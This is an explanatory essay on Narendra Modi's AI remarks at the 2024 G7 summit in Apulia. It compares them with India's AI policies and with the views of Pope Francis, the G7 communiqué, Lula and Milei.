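# Narendra Modi's remarks on AI at the 2024 G7 summit in Apulia

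## The session and the text of Modi's address

Narendra Modi, the prime minister of India, spoke about artificial intelligence (AI) on 14 June 2024 as an invited guest at the G7 summit in Apulia, southern Italy. The G7 is an informal group of Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, and the European Union also takes part. Its members take turns hosting a yearly summit, which usually includes an outreach session for invited leaders of other countries and heads of international organisations. India is not a member but often attends. According to the news agency ANI, in ThePrint's *G7 Summit* (2024), this was India's eleventh summit and Modi's fifth in a row.

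### The session

The 2024 summit was the group's fiftieth and ran from 13 to 15 June at Borgo Egnazia, a resort near Fasano. Besides India, Italy invited Algeria, Argentina, Brazil, Jordan, Kenya, Mauritania, Tunisia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United Arab Emirates, along with Pope Francis and the heads of the United Nations, the International Monetary Fund, the World Bank, the OECD and the African Development Bank.

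Giorgia Meloni, the Italian prime minister, explained the guest list in *President Meloni's opening address at the working session 'Artificial Intelligence, Energy, Africa-Mediterranean'* (2024). She said that Apulia had long been a bridge between West and East, and that inviting so many guests there sent a message that the G7 would never accept a narrative of the "West against the rest". Reuters reported in West Hawaii Today's *G7 confronts China on commerce, pope talks about AI* that Meloni wanted to show that the G7 was not an aloof, exclusive club. She listed AI first among the pressing challenges, for "the opportunities it opens up and the risks it hides", followed by the Mediterranean, Africa and climate change. She gave no further reason for putting AI first. She had invited the Pope to speak about AI, as CBS News' *Pope Francis is first pope to address G7 summit* (2024) reported,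 and she gave him the floor.

No pope had attended a G7 summit before. Francis sat at a huge oval table between Meloni and the French president, Emmanuel Macron, according to *Leaders applaud pope at G7* (2024), by the Italian news agency ANSA. After he finished speaking, Meloni thanked him for being willing to stay and listen to the other leaders. ANSA reported that she then asked the press to leave because the rest of the session was closed.

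Modi spoke in the closed part of the session, so outsiders know his speech from the text that the Indian government published that evening. The text is on PMIndia, the website of his office, and on his personal site, where *PM Modi's remarks at the G7 Summit Outreach Session in Italy* (2024) is timestamped 21:54 Indian time (18:24 in Italy). *At G7 Modi says that his historic victory is a victory*, published by the Indian news site The Wire, quotes from a copy released by the foreign ministry. There is no public record of Modi departing from the text when he spoke.

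Modi probably spoke in Hindi, though no published source confirms it. An earlier set of his G7 remarks, on the website of the Embassy of India, Copenhagen, ends with a note that the English is an approximate translation and that he delivered the original in Hindi. The 2024 text has no such note, but it opens with "Namaskar". The first report by the Press Trust of India (PTI), in The Siasat Daily's *At G7 Outreach session, PM Modi calls for ending monopoly in technology*, has slightly different English from the official version. The differences could come from separate translations of one Hindi speech or from a reporter's editing. Modi's personal site, narendramodi.in, also has a Hindi page for the speech, but the Hindi could just as well be the translation. The original language matters a little because the speech's interpretation depends a good deal on single words such as "monopoly", which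 a translator may have chosen.

No video of the address seems to be public. The Indian government's record of the trip, the Press Information Bureau's *Prime Minister Visits Abroad* (2024), lists eight releases and dozens of photographs, some of them from the outreach session, but no recording of the speech. The footage that ANI described in ThePrint comes from the open part of the session and shows Modi hugging the Pope, then chatting with Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, in the next seat.

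### The address from start to finish

Without the forms of address, the English text is 832 words long. AI accounts for about an eighth of it.

| Part, in order | Words | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Thanks and greetings | 64 | 8% |
| India's election | 239 | 29% |
| Technology in general | 141 | 17% |
| AI | 101 | 12% |
| Energy and climate | 133 | 16% |
| Development, the Global South and Africa | 126 | 15% |
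| Close | 28 | 3% |

Modi thanked Meloni, wished the German chancellor, Olaf Scholz, a happy birthday, and then discussed the Indian election, whose results had come out ten days before. He said that 640 million of about 970 million voters had taken part, with more than 5 million voting machines and 15 million polling staff. He called his third consecutive term a victory for the whole democratic world. The Wire led its report with that line. It also reported that his Bharatiya Janata Party had lost its majority and needed allies to govern, and that the opposition had complained of slow counting and alleged foul play in close contests, none of which Modi mentioned.

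In the election passage, Modi also gave the speech's only concrete example of technology in use, saying it had made the whole electoral process "fair and transparent". The same two adjectives come first in his list for AI in the next passage, though he did not connect the two uses.

After technology and AI, Modi turned to energy, which he discussed at greater length and in more specific terms than AI. He named four principles (availability, accessibility, affordability and acceptability), gave 2070 as India's target year for net zero emissions, and asked everyone present to join a campaign he had started on 5 June, in which people plant a tree in their mother's name. He also claimed that India was the first country to meet all its commitments under the UN climate talks ahead of time. In a post on X that day, however, he wrote that India was still "working to fulfil" them.

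Next he turned to his aim of a developed India by 2047, then to the Global South, and lastly to Africa. The Global South is a loose name for the developing and emerging countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Middle East. He did not mention the Mediterranean, the session's remaining subject.

### The technology passage, sentence by sentence

The passage on technology has fifteen sentences, and Modi first mentions AI in the tenth. He begins by calling the twenty-first century the century of technology and saying that technology influences almost every part of life. In the third sentence, he says that technology gives people the courage to go to the moon but also "creates challenges like cyber security".

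Modi then says that leaders must together ensure that the benefits of technology reach "all sections of society", that every person can realise their potential, that social inequalities shrink, and that technology expands human powers "instead of limiting them". He calls this a responsibility as well as a desire. He speaks here of people and sections of society and does not mention a division between rich and poor countries.

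Most of the Indian press reported the sixth sentence, "We have to convert monopoly in technology into mass usage." Modi names no company, country or product, and he does not say who should do the converting. "Monopoly" suggests competition law, under which governments break up or regulate dominant firms. But mass usage doesn't require that, since a billion people can use a technology that a single firm owns. Modi's wording calls for wide use but leaves unclear whether he also wants wide ownership. The sentence applies to technology in general, including AI.

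Modi says leaders can lay the foundation of an inclusive society only if technology is also "creative, not destructive". "Destructive" could cover weapons, fraud or lost jobs, but he gives no example. In the ninth sentence, he credits India with a "human-centric approach" to building a better future. This describes India's approach in general and leads into his remarks on AI.

The six sentences on AI mostly list what India has done. India was "among the first few countries" to write a national AI strategy (a 2018 paper). It launched an AI mission based on that strategy in 2024, a government funding programme that Modi says derives from the mantra "AI for All". India promotes cooperation among all countries as a founding member and lead chair of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence, an intergovernmental forum on AI policy. India also hosted the 2023 summit of the G20, a group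 of large economies, and stressed the importance of international governance of AI there. Modi does not say what form that governance should take.

Only the last of the six is about the future. Modi says India "will continue to work" with every other country towards AI that is "transparent, fair, secure, accessible and responsible". He defines none of the five adjectives, and each could mean several things. A transparent AI system might be one whose developer publishes its training data, or one that tells users they are talking to a machine. "Secure" might refer to his earlier mention of cyber security, or it might mean safe in a broader sense. "Accessible" is the easiest to interpret because it fits the earlier sentences about mass usage and benefits for everyone. By saying "continue", Modi commits India to what it was already doing, and he attaches no proposal, sum of money or deadline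 to that commitment.

Cyber security is the only specific danger Modi mentions in the passage, and he treats it as a problem of technology in general. He does not mention autonomous weapons, humans losing control of AI systems, or the most advanced models and the companies that build them, and he does not ask for binding rules. He also does not mention the Hiroshima AI Process, the G7's own work on a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers. He greets "His Holiness" at the start but does not respond to the Pope's speech.

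These omissions are weak evidence about what Modi believes. He had one short turn in a session on four subjects and spent 101 words on AI, so he may have left out risks he takes seriously. The text does support a judgement about his priorities, since he used his few sentences on technology before the G7 to discuss who benefits from it and India's record.

### The Global South and the headlines

Modi turns to the Global South two passages later, after energy. He says that its countries "are bearing the brunt of global uncertainties and tensions" and that India considers it a responsibility to put their concerns on the world stage. As an example, he says that the G20 made the African Union a permanent member under India's chairmanship. He promises that India will keep contributing to the development, stability and security of African countries. He does not mention AI or any other technology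 in this part.

Modi never explicitly ties AI to the Global South. His sentence about monopoly comes closest, since a listener from a developing country could easily take it to be about technology that rich countries hold and poor ones lack. His wish for technology to reach "all sections of society" is also faintly echoed in his later promise that India's development will leave "no section of the society" behind, though that promise is about Indians.

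The official summary of the speech, on PMIndia (2024), also keeps the two subjects apart, with AI in one paragraph and the Global South in the last. It omits the monopoly sentence, cyber security and the five adjectives, but reports that Modi described India's success in using digital technology to deliver public services, which the full text does not mention. He may have added this as he spoke, or the summary may draw on a fuller brief. In his own post on X, Modi repeated his points about "the wide scale usage of technology for human progress" and cyber security.

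Newspapers treated the sentence on monopoly as the centre of the speech. PTI reported in The Siasat Daily that Modi "spoke extensively" on ending monopoly in technology, with particular emphasis on AI. In the published text, he devotes ten words to it before mentioning AI, and he says "convert", not "end". Onmanorama (2024), drawing on PTI, repeated "extensively" but quoted the passage in full, so readers could check. ANI, in The Free Press Journal's *At G7 Summit, PM Modi Calls For Mass Usage Of Technology* (2024), more accurately called the address brief. Its report also mentions India's digital payment and identity systems, which are not in the speech.

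Other outlets made smaller changes to what Modi said. In a subheading, the Deccan Chronicle described India as the "first" to create a national AI strategy, though its article correctly placed India among the first. India.com's headline, *At G7 Outreach summit, PM Modi Call For Ending Monopoly In Technology* (2024), continues with a call for a human-centric approach "for AI", which narrows a phrase Modi had used to describe India's approach as a whole.

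Some headlines put technology and the Global South side by side. R. Anil Kumar's article for India Strategic is titled *PM Narendra Modi on monopoly in tech, Global South in G7 address*. Kuldeep Singh's report for the news agency Informist, *At G7 summit, Modi makes case for prioritising Global South concerns* (2024), led with the Global South and put AI second. Both fairly list Modi's topics, but a reader who saw only Kumar's headline could conclude that Modi had complained of a technology monopoly on behalf of poor countries. Ashok Sharma's *Modi and Meloni at the G7*, for the Australian Institute of International Affairs, came closer to that reading. It puts both Modi's call for an end to monopolies and his concern for the poor of the Global South under the heading of "technological equity".

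Modi did not present the monopoly sentence as a plea for the Global South, but journalists who had followed earlier statements from India had some reason to hear it as one. In his departure statement of 13 June, on PMIndia (2024), Modi named the session's four subjects and called the meeting a chance to discuss "issues which are crucial for the Global South". His foreign secretary, Vinay Kwatra, told reporters that India had always brought such issues to the fore at the G7. Manish Chand, who quoted Kwatra in India Writes' *G7 summit in Italy Modi to showcase India as leader*, himself counted AI among the topics that affect the interests of developing countries.

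## The Indian programmes and forums behind his words

The AI passage in Apulia was mostly a list of Indian initiatives, and Modi did not explain how they supported his call for mass usage. His government's earlier papers and speeches supply a fairly strong argument. Many Indians have no doctor, good teacher or farming adviser nearby because these professionals are scarce and expensive. Software is much cheaper to spread, so AI could help these Indians a great deal if it is available in their own language at a price they can afford. Companies tend to build for customers with money, so the state has to intervene, and India can say it has done this before.

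The usual examples are Aadhaar and UPI. Aadhaar is a twelve-digit identity number, linked to fingerprints and iris scans, that the government has issued to more than 1.3 billion people since 2010. Someone with no other papers can use it to open a bank account or claim a welfare payment. UPI, the Unified Payments Interface, dates from 2016 and lets people pay each other by phone, whichever banks they use, usually for free. By mid-2024 Indians were making more than 13 billion UPI payments a month. A non-profit company owned by banks runs the shared network, and competing private apps use it.

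Modi named neither UPI nor Aadhaar in the published text. UPI fits his sentence about monopoly and mass usage well, since a single company could easily have owned such a payments network, but two apps, Walmart's PhonePe and Google Pay, handle most of the payments. Aadhaar has excluded some people, including poor families who lost food rations when scanners failed to read their fingerprints. AI is a harder case than either, because the best models cost far more to build and run than a payments network, and foreign companies own them.

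### The 2018 strategy

The strategy Modi cited is NITI Aayog's *National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, published in June 2018. The finance minister had asked NITI Aayog, the government's policy think tank, to write it in that year's budget speech. The paper introduced the slogan #AIforAll, which Modi called a "mantra" in Apulia.

NITI Aayog chose five sectors where it thought private companies alone would not deliver what society needed: healthcare, agriculture, education, smart cities and infrastructure, and transport. The clearest example is agriculture, where a McKinsey study had put AI's potential value in the bottom third of 19 sectors. NITI Aayog thought this might explain why so few companies were interested. In healthcare, it pointed to Tata Memorial, a cancer hospital in Mumbai, where more than a fifth of new patients in 2015 came from four northern and eastern states, travelling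 over 1,800 kilometres on average.

It also named five barriers to adoption:

- too few people with AI expertise
- too little usable data
- high costs and low awareness
- weak privacy and security, including a lack of formal rules on anonymising data
- too little collaboration

To deal with the shortage of expertise, NITI Aayog proposed two kinds of research centre. Centres of Research Excellence would do basic research, and International Centres of Transformational AI would work with companies to turn it into applications. NITI Aayog also suggested shared computing facilities and a national marketplace for data and models.

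The paper's most ambitious idea was to make India an AI "garage" for the developing world. If a company built a tool for early diagnosis of tuberculosis in India, for example, other countries in Asia and Africa could adopt it. NITI Aayog wrote that solving a problem for India means solving it for "40% or more of the world". The paper linked AI to the Global South much more directly than Modi did in Apulia. NITI Aayog also acknowledged that India was "some distance away" from consistently producing pioneering AI of its own, and recommended adapting technology from elsewhere while building research at home.

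Modi called the document a national strategy, as its title does, but it was a discussion paper. In the foreword, Amitabh Kant, then the chief executive of NITI Aayog, described it as an "essential pre-read" and said that it deliberately left out execution and costs because those needed wider consultation. Progress afterwards was slow. According to the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2021*, the electronics ministry proposed its own national AI programme in 2019, with ₹400 crore (4 billion rupees). Late that year the government set up a committee to decide which agency should do what.

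Modi said India was "among the first few countries" to have a national AI strategy. The AI Index lists five from 2017: Canada, China, Japan, Finland and the United Arab Emirates. France followed in March 2018, so India was seventh at best. *An Overview of National AI Strategies* (Dutton, 2018) used a looser definition and also included Denmark, Italy and the European Commission, all of which published before June 2018. That would make India tenth at best. But *Building an AI World* (Kung, 2020), a survey for the Canadian research organisation CIFAR, counted 28 published strategies by January 2020, 16 of which governments had finalised only since November 2018. India was clearly early, especially for a developing country, though "among the first dozen" would have been a safer claim.

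### The critics and a partial answer

The Centre for Internet and Society, an Indian research group, responded within days. In *NITI Aayog Discussion Paper*, Abraham, Hickok and colleagues (2018) welcomed the strategy as a well-researched step but found large gaps. They noted that India had no comprehensive privacy law, yet NITI Aayog had suggested "sophisticated" surveillance and social media monitoring for smart cities. It had not discussed a right to have automated decisions explained or to opt out of them.

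On accountability, they objected that NITI Aayog had shifted the discussion from who is liable for harm to whether a system can explain its decisions. They wanted a human in the loop wherever an AI system put safety or human rights at serious risk. They also found that the strategy did not address making AI "accessible" to disabled people, even though a government task force had made AI for disabled people one of its ten priority areas earlier that year.

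Abraham and colleagues objected most sharply to the garage idea. Without strong rules, they argued, India would be using its own people "as test subjects for technologies whose effects are unknown". This worry seems fair, since the plan appealed to companies partly because they could try things out in India at great scale. They also wanted the government to stop companies from hoarding user data and forming monopolies, which is a more concrete proposal about monopoly than anything in Modi's address.

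NITI Aayog wanted stronger intellectual property protection for AI. In *Welcome AI!*, the digital rights group SFLC.in feared that large corporations would file patent claims first and block smaller firms. It also thought that proposals such as intelligent tutoring were out of touch with state schools that struggled to provide basic computing.

NITI Aayog later addressed some of this. In July 2020 it released a draft on responsible AI. *Comments on NITI AAYOG Working Document* (Mohandas, Basu and Tandon, 2020), also written for the Centre for Internet and Society, called the draft a significant statement of intent that needed next steps. The final version, *Approach Document for India Part 1* (NITI Aayog, 2021), set out seven principles based on the Indian constitution. It covered privacy, accountability and the danger that a faulty automated decision could cut someone off from a public service.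 It also recognised that people often don't know they are talking to a chatbot, an issue the earlier critics had found missing.

The 2021 paper gave only a partial answer. It dealt with "narrow" AI, meaning systems built for specific tasks, and explicitly set aside more general systems. It left enforcement to a second part, *Approach Document for India Part 2*, which Satish and Syal (2021) wrote for NITI Aayog that August. Neither part had the force of law. Parliament passed a data protection act in 2023, but the government had not yet brought it into force when Modi spoke in Apulia.

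### The IndiaAI Mission as approved

The cabinet, with Modi in the chair, approved the IndiaAI Mission on 7 March 2024. Its budget was ₹10,371.92 crore over five years, or about $1.25 billion. The announcement on PMIndia gave it seven components:

| Component | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Compute capacity | At least 10,000 GPUs, the chips on which most AI models run, and a marketplace for AI services and ready-trained models |
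| Innovation centre | Large Indian models that handle text, images and other data |
| Datasets platform | One place to find non-personal data |
| Application development | AI tools for problems that ministries and states put forward |
| FutureSkills | More university courses, and AI labs in smaller cities |
| Startup financing | Money for young AI companies |
| Safe and trusted AI | Tools, checklists and guidelines for responsible use |

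Of the mission's components, computing power bears most directly on "monopoly" and "mass usage". Training a large model takes thousands of GPUs, and a few rich companies buy most of them. A university lab that wants to build a crop adviser in Marathi can't compete with those buyers and has to rent chips at market prices. Under the mission, private data centres would supply the GPUs and the government would pay part of the bill. More people could then afford to build AI, and some of them would presumably make things that ordinary Indians need. Others could skip training and use a ready-made model from the marketplace. In a post that day, Modi singled out help for startups and wider access to computing.

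The mission directly subsidises startups and researchers, which doesn't guarantee that farmers will benefit. Its 10,000 GPUs were also a modest number, given that Mark Zuckerberg had said in January 2024 that Meta alone would have about 350,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips by the end of the year. Because Nvidia dominated the GPU market, India would still depend on a near-monopoly for hardware even as it spread the use of AI. The mission also tries to widen ownership, through Indian models and what the announcement called "tech sovereignty", but it has few GPUs for that purpose.

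Modi said India had launched the mission "on the basis of" the 2018 strategy. This is plausible, since both include shared computing, a marketplace and training. But the mission leaves out the strategy's two kinds of research centre, and the cabinet announcement used the slogan "Making AI in India and Making AI Work for India", with no mention of AI for All. "Launched" also slightly overstates the mission's progress, since the government first invited companies to supply computing on 16 August 2024, two months after the speech, according to the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology's parliamentary answer *IndiaAI Mission* (2024).

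### GPAI and the speech of December 2023

The Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) began in 2020 with India among its founding members. It brought governments together with outside experts to work on practical AI projects but could not make binding rules. By December 2023 it had 29 members, according to narendramodi.in's *PM inaugurates annual Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) Summit*. Lead chair was an elected post, and the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology explained that India was incoming chair in 2023, lead chair in 2024 and outgoing chair in 2025. Modi's description was therefore accurate. The post let India host meetings and shape the agenda but gave it no power over other members.

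India hosted GPAI's annual summit in New Delhi in December 2023. Its declaration covered misinformation, unemployment, lack of transparency and fairness, and threats to personal data, intellectual property, human rights and democratic values, according to The Assam Tribune's *GPAI member countries adopt New Delhi declaration on AI, its responsible use*. Members promised to promote safe, secure and trustworthy AI within their own jurisdictions through regulations or standards "as appropriate", which left each government free to decide what to do. GPAI also claimed in the official text that it had contributed to the G7's statement on the Hiroshima AI Process.

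Modi opened the GPAI summit on 12 December 2023 with a speech devoted to AI, and he sounded much more worried than he did in Apulia six months later. In PMIndia's *PM's address at the inauguration of GPAI Summit 2023* (2023), he said AI could become the most important tool of development in the century and also play "the greatest role in destroying" it. He named deepfakes, data theft, threats to cyber security and terrorists getting hold of AI tools or AI-equipped weapons. Of these, only cyber security appears in the Apulia text.

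He also proposed that countries agree on a global framework for ethical AI within a fixed time, with protocols for testing and deploying "high-risk or frontier AI tools". He asked whether developers could watermark AI-generated material and whether auditors could grade AI tools red, yellow or green according to their capabilities. He raised retraining for workers too. He clearly knew about such risks and had called for action, which is good evidence that he left them out at the G7 because he lacked time or chose to emphasise other things.

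The December speech also helps in interpreting the monopoly sentence. Modi said that unequal access to technology had widened inequality in the last century and that humanity had to avoid repeating the mistake. He promised that no country would be left behind, and said that countries in the Global South would accept AI if they could see that they had a crucial role in developing it. Many journalists read the monopoly sentence as a complaint about rich and poor countries. The December speech makes that reading more reasonable than the Apulia text alone would, though it doesn't prove what he meant by "monopoly" in June.

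### The G20 declaration

The G20 summit that Modi cited took place in New Delhi in September 2023. The declaration that the G20 (2023) adopted there has a section on AI whose heading ends "Responsibly for Good and for All". Its central commitment, as quoted in the G20 Research Group's *2023 G20 New Delhi Summit Final Compliance Report* (2024), is to promote international cooperation and "further discussions on international governance for AI". The stated aims are to unlock AI's potential, "equitably share its benefits and mitigate risks".

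A G20 declaration is a political promise that creates no legal duties, and here the leaders promised mainly to keep talking. The G20 Research Group at the University of Toronto grades members on whether they keep such promises, but a bad grade carries no penalty. The Indian government's reading of the declaration leaned towards light regulation. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology told parliament that it commits members to a "pro-innovation" approach that maximises benefits and considers risks.

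Leaders at the same summit welcomed a framework for digital public infrastructure, meaning shared systems like India's Aadhaar and UPI, though Deccan Herald's *G20 leaders call for global governance for AI, inclusive digital public infra* quoted them calling it "voluntary and suggested". In March 2024, India also co-sponsored a UN resolution on AI, which the United States proposed and the General Assembly adopted without a vote. StratNews Global's *Modi underlines AI for all in G7 address* noted that the resolution was also non-binding.

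### The origin of the five adjectives

Modi did not say where he got his five adjectives for AI. The obvious candidates are NITI Aayog's seven principles and the AI principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The OECD adopted its principles in 2019 and updated them in May 2024, a month before the Apulia summit. By then 47 governments had committed to them, according to the American National Standards Institute's *OECD Updates AI Principles* (2024). The G20 based its 2019 AI principles on the OECD's, and in December 2023 Modi said that the New Delhi declaration had reaffirmed the G20 principles.

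| Modi's word | OECD principles | NITI Aayog's 2021 principles |
|---|---|---|
| Transparent | Transparency and explainability | Transparency |
| Fair | Fairness, as part of human rights and democratic values | Equality; inclusivity and non-discrimination |
| Secure | Robustness, security and safety | Privacy and security; safety and reliability |
| Accessible | None; inclusive growth is closest | None; inclusivity and non-discrimination is closest |
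| Responsible | Accountability is closest | Accountability is closest |

Four of the five terms are standard in AI ethics. NITI Aayog wrote in 2018 that most discussion of AI ethics came from a framework of fairness, accountability and transparency. Nearly every list of AI principles also includes security. "Responsible" is so common that both organisations use it to describe their whole approach.

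Of Modi's five adjectives for AI, "accessible" is the distinctive one, though the idea isn't uniquely Indian. The OECD's *AI principles*, in their separate advice to governments, recommend fostering access to data, computing and AI technologies, whereas Modi treated accessibility as a quality that AI itself should have. The word fits the 2018 strategy, which aimed to tackle problems of "access, affordability" and scarce expertise. Modi also included "accessibility" among his four principles for energy in the same address. In the December speech he had used a different list, "Transformative, Transparent and Trusted", so the five adjectives were probably not a settled formula.

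Privacy is missing from his list. Both the OECD and NITI Aayog include it by name, and Abraham and colleagues had found the 2018 strategy weak on it. Modi may have meant "secure" or "responsible" to cover it, but he didn't say so.

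## Where the Pope, the G7 and other guests differed from him

Modi's speech left out privacy, weapons, the companies that own AI and who should write the rules, all of which other people at the summit raised. Pope Francis opened the session with an address entirely about AI, and the G7 leaders gave AI a section of their communiqué. Two other guests, presidents Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva of Brazil and Javier Milei of Argentina, wanted very different things from AI.

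### The Pope on choosing and deciding

Francis prepared a text of about 3,000 words, which the Holy See Press Office published in full in *Participation of the Holy Father Francis in the G7 at Borgo Egnazia* (2024). He read only part of it aloud, so some of his points may have reached the leaders only on paper.

Pope Francis called AI "an exciting and fearsome tool", and his fear was mostly about control. He argued that a knife is controlled by the person using it, while an AI system can adapt to its task and make choices on its own to reach a goal. He said a machine chooses by picking among options using fixed criteria or statistics, but a decision also takes practical wisdom, which Greek philosophers called *phronesis*. Francis held that only people can decide in this sense, so they must keep decisions for themselves, however well machines choose. He said that human dignity depends on "proper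 human control".

Francis's example was software that helps judges decide whether a prisoner can serve a sentence at home. The program predicts whether the prisoner will reoffend, using the type of offence, behaviour in prison and a psychological assessment. It may also have data on ethnic origin, education and credit rating. Francis objected that these categories can carry prejudice, that an old unpaid parking fine could count against someone, and that people change in ways a machine can't take into account. A judge who nearly always follows the score has in practice handed over the decision, even if the judge still signs the order. Human control therefore has to involve more than signing, but Francis didn't say how much more.

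The Pope asked governments to reconsider lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person's order, and "ultimately ban their use". Modi didn't mention weapons in Apulia, but in December 2023 India was one of a handful of countries that voted against a UN General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, arguing that the existing talks in Geneva were the right forum.

Francis said early in the address that the good or harm AI does will depend on its use, and later that "no innovation is neutral". These claims are in slight tension. He explained the second by saying that people build a technology for a purpose, and that it lets some people do things while preventing others. Users can still choose to use it well or badly, but its makers have already narrowed their options.

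Modi offered mass usage as the answer to monopoly. By Pope Francis's reasoning, it could make one kind of monopoly worse, because everyone who relies on the same few systems also takes in their makers' view of the world. Francis warned that generative AI could strengthen "a dominant culture's advantage" by repeating whatever it finds most often. His description understates what these systems can do, but his concern doesn't depend on it. A model trained mostly on English text may serve a Marathi speaker badly even if it is free.

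Pope Francis came closest to Modi on inequality. He warned that AI could bring "greater injustice between advanced and developing nations", and between social classes. He also said that ever more powerful microchips were one reason a few well-equipped nations dominated the use of AI. Modi spoke only of social inequalities, so Francis made the Global South's complaint about AI more directly than Modi did.

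As a remedy, Francis praised the Rome Call for AI Ethics, a set of principles from 2020 that Microsoft and IBM signed alongside a Vatican academy. He also said politics had to create the conditions for AI to be used well, but didn't name an institution to do it. In his message for the World Day of Peace that January, which he cited several times in the address, he had urged countries to adopt a binding treaty on AI.

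### The G7's code of conduct and the AI Hub

In their communiqué, the G7 leaders promised to promote "safe, secure, and trustworthy AI" and to take a "risk-based approach", which usually means stricter demands on the systems or uses that could do the most harm. They had little choice but to accept that policies "may vary across G7 members", because the European Union had just adopted a binding AI law, while the United States relied largely on voluntary commitments from companies.

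The G7's main joint project was the Hiroshima AI Process, which began after its 2023 summit in that city. It produced guiding principles and a voluntary code of conduct for organisations developing the most advanced AI. A developer that follows the code tests its models before and after release, publishes their capabilities and limits, protects them from theft and works on ways to label AI-generated material. The risks it should look for include models copying themselves or training other models. The G7 had therefore at least considered the loss of control that worried Francis, though the leaders did not discuss it in the communiqué.

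In Apulia the leaders backed a framework for developers to report how they apply the code, and a "brand" to identify those that take part. The OECD launched the framework in February 2025, according to *News & Updates* from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. Joining is optional, and *G7 Digital & Tech Working Group Finalizes Reporting Framework*, from Italy's Department for Digital Transformation, describes the purpose as monitoring organisations' "voluntary adoption" of the code. Before the summit, the G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto had called the binding language of the Hiroshima framework "relatively weak". It pointed out that the G7 suggested security controls without specifying them and committed no money to safety research.

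Countries outside the G7 can support the Hiroshima AI Process by joining its Friends Group. The group began on 2 May 2024 with 49 countries and regions, according to *Australia joins Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group*, published by Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources. By March 2026 it had 66 (Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group, 2026).

It is unclear whether India belonged to the group when Modi spoke. Kenya, another guest in Apulia, joined on 14 May 2024. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications does not list India among the countries that joined between the launch and the end of 2024, so India either joined at the launch or was still outside the group at the end of that year. It probably belonged by July 2026. In a joint statement, Modi and the Japanese prime minister promised to deepen cooperation "within" the group, according to the text from Japan's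 Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Digital Policy Alert's *Prime Ministers of Japan and India adopted joint statement on cooperation* (2026) dates the statement to 2 July.

Two other passages of the communiqué are closer to Modi's sentence about monopoly and mass usage. In one, the G7 leaders encouraged their competition authorities to monitor the AI industry and "prevent adverse effects at an early stage". If Modi meant that a few firms hold too much power, the G7's response was more practical than his, though monitoring is a mild step that the authorities could already take.

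The leaders also welcomed Italy's decision to set up an AI Hub for Sustainable Development with the United Nations Development Programme. The hub would bring together governments, companies and others to support "local AI digital ecosystems" in developing countries, with things like computing power and training. This is similar to Modi's idea of mass usage, but the G7 wrote about helping countries build AI, while Modi spoke about benefits reaching every section of society. The leaders gave no budget for the hub in the AI section.

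The G7 partly agreed with Francis. The leaders wrote that AI must not interfere with "the decision-making power of judges", which is close to his point about the prison software. They differed from him on weapons. They wanted a framework for "responsible" military use of AI and asked more countries to endorse two existing political declarations, neither of which bans autonomous weapons.

### Lula and Milei

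Lula described the monopoly problem much more precisely than Modi. In the full Portuguese text, printed in Congresso em Foco's *No G7, Lula diz que conflito em Gaza é vingança*, he said that digital power was concentrated to an unprecedented degree in a small number of people and companies, based in an even smaller number of countries, and that AI increased these asymmetries. He wanted AI to be safe, transparent and emancipatory, to respect human rights and protect personal data, and above all to be a tool for peace and not for war.

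Lula also wanted AI with "the face of the Global South" that would strengthen cultural and linguistic diversity and develop poorer countries' digital economies. The Brazilian Report's *Lula calls for global AI regulations G7 summit* (2024) includes an editor's bracketed insertion that makes the phrase describe a regulatory framework. In the Portuguese, it describes AI itself, so Lula was asking for different technology as well as different rules. His request is close to the Pope's worry about a dominant culture.

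Lula called for "international and intergovernmental governance" of AI in which every state has a seat. Such a body would look a lot like the United Nations, though he did not name the UN in this passage and later in the speech complained that existing institutions of governance were not working and perpetuated privilege. In February 2026 he said explicitly that the UN should lead, as ANBA's *Brazil's Lula calls for UN-led AI governance* reported.

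Lula's speech is a useful check on Modi's because both men spoke as guests in the closed part of the session. As Verdélio (2024) reported for the news service Agência Brasil, Lula's office also released the text of a speech that nobody had broadcast. Lula covered companies, privacy, war and who should govern AI in about 140 words. Modi's passages on technology and AI come to 242 words but don't cover companies, privacy or war. Lack of time therefore probably doesn't explain these omissions, and Modi more likely chose to use the space for India's record.

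Milei's own text does not seem to be public. El Doce's *Cumbre del G7 entre lo urgente y lo trascendente* (2024), an opinion column from an Argentine television channel, reports that he offered Argentina as a centre for AI development. The columnist thought this could be very useful for the country but found the Pope's contribution deeper.

Three days before the session, the Financial Times published an interview with Demian Reidel, who headed Milei's council of economic advisers. Reidel pitched Argentina to technology companies as a "hedge" in case Europe and the United States regulated them more tightly, according to PYMNTS. El Cronista's *Milei quiere convertir a Argentina en un centro mundial de inteligencia artificial* reported that Milei wanted the country to become the world's fourth AI centre. He has kept to this line, promising technology companies "unregulated" AI in June 2026,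 according to Buenos Aires Times' *Milei promises tech firms new laws and 'unregulated' AI in Argentina* (2026).

Blinder, López and Vera (2025), in *Imaginarios geopolíticos sobre la inteligencia artificial en las políticas exterior y doméstica*, described Milei's plan in three parts: Argentina would become a world centre for AI, the state would not interfere, and Patagonia's cold land and plentiful energy would attract data centres. They were sceptical. A Stanford ranking of 36 countries from November 2024 put India fourth and Brazil 33rd and did not include Argentina. Milei was also cutting public spending on science, and by the end of 2024 the big technology companies had expressed interest but made no major investments. They argued that data centres use a lot of energy and water but create few skilled jobs and keep little of AI's value in the host country.

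Modi and Milei both wanted investment and home-grown industry, but they differed on the role of government. India was about to subsidise computing power for its own startups and researchers, while Milei hoped that foreign companies would come if the government did less.

### Where they parted

The table sums up the positions. Milei's row relies on his government's statements outside the session.

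| | Main danger | Who should make the rules | Should the rules bind? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modi | People missing out on the benefits | Unclear; he cited the G20 and GPAI | Silent |
| Pope Francis | Loss of human control, with injustice as a further worry | Politics, through no named body | Yes for a weapons ban; otherwise silent |
| G7 | Several, unranked | Member governments, working with the OECD and GPAI | The code is voluntary; national laws vary |
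| Lula | Concentration of power in a few companies and countries | A body with a seat for every state | Silent |
| Milei | Too much regulation | Each country | As few rules as possible |

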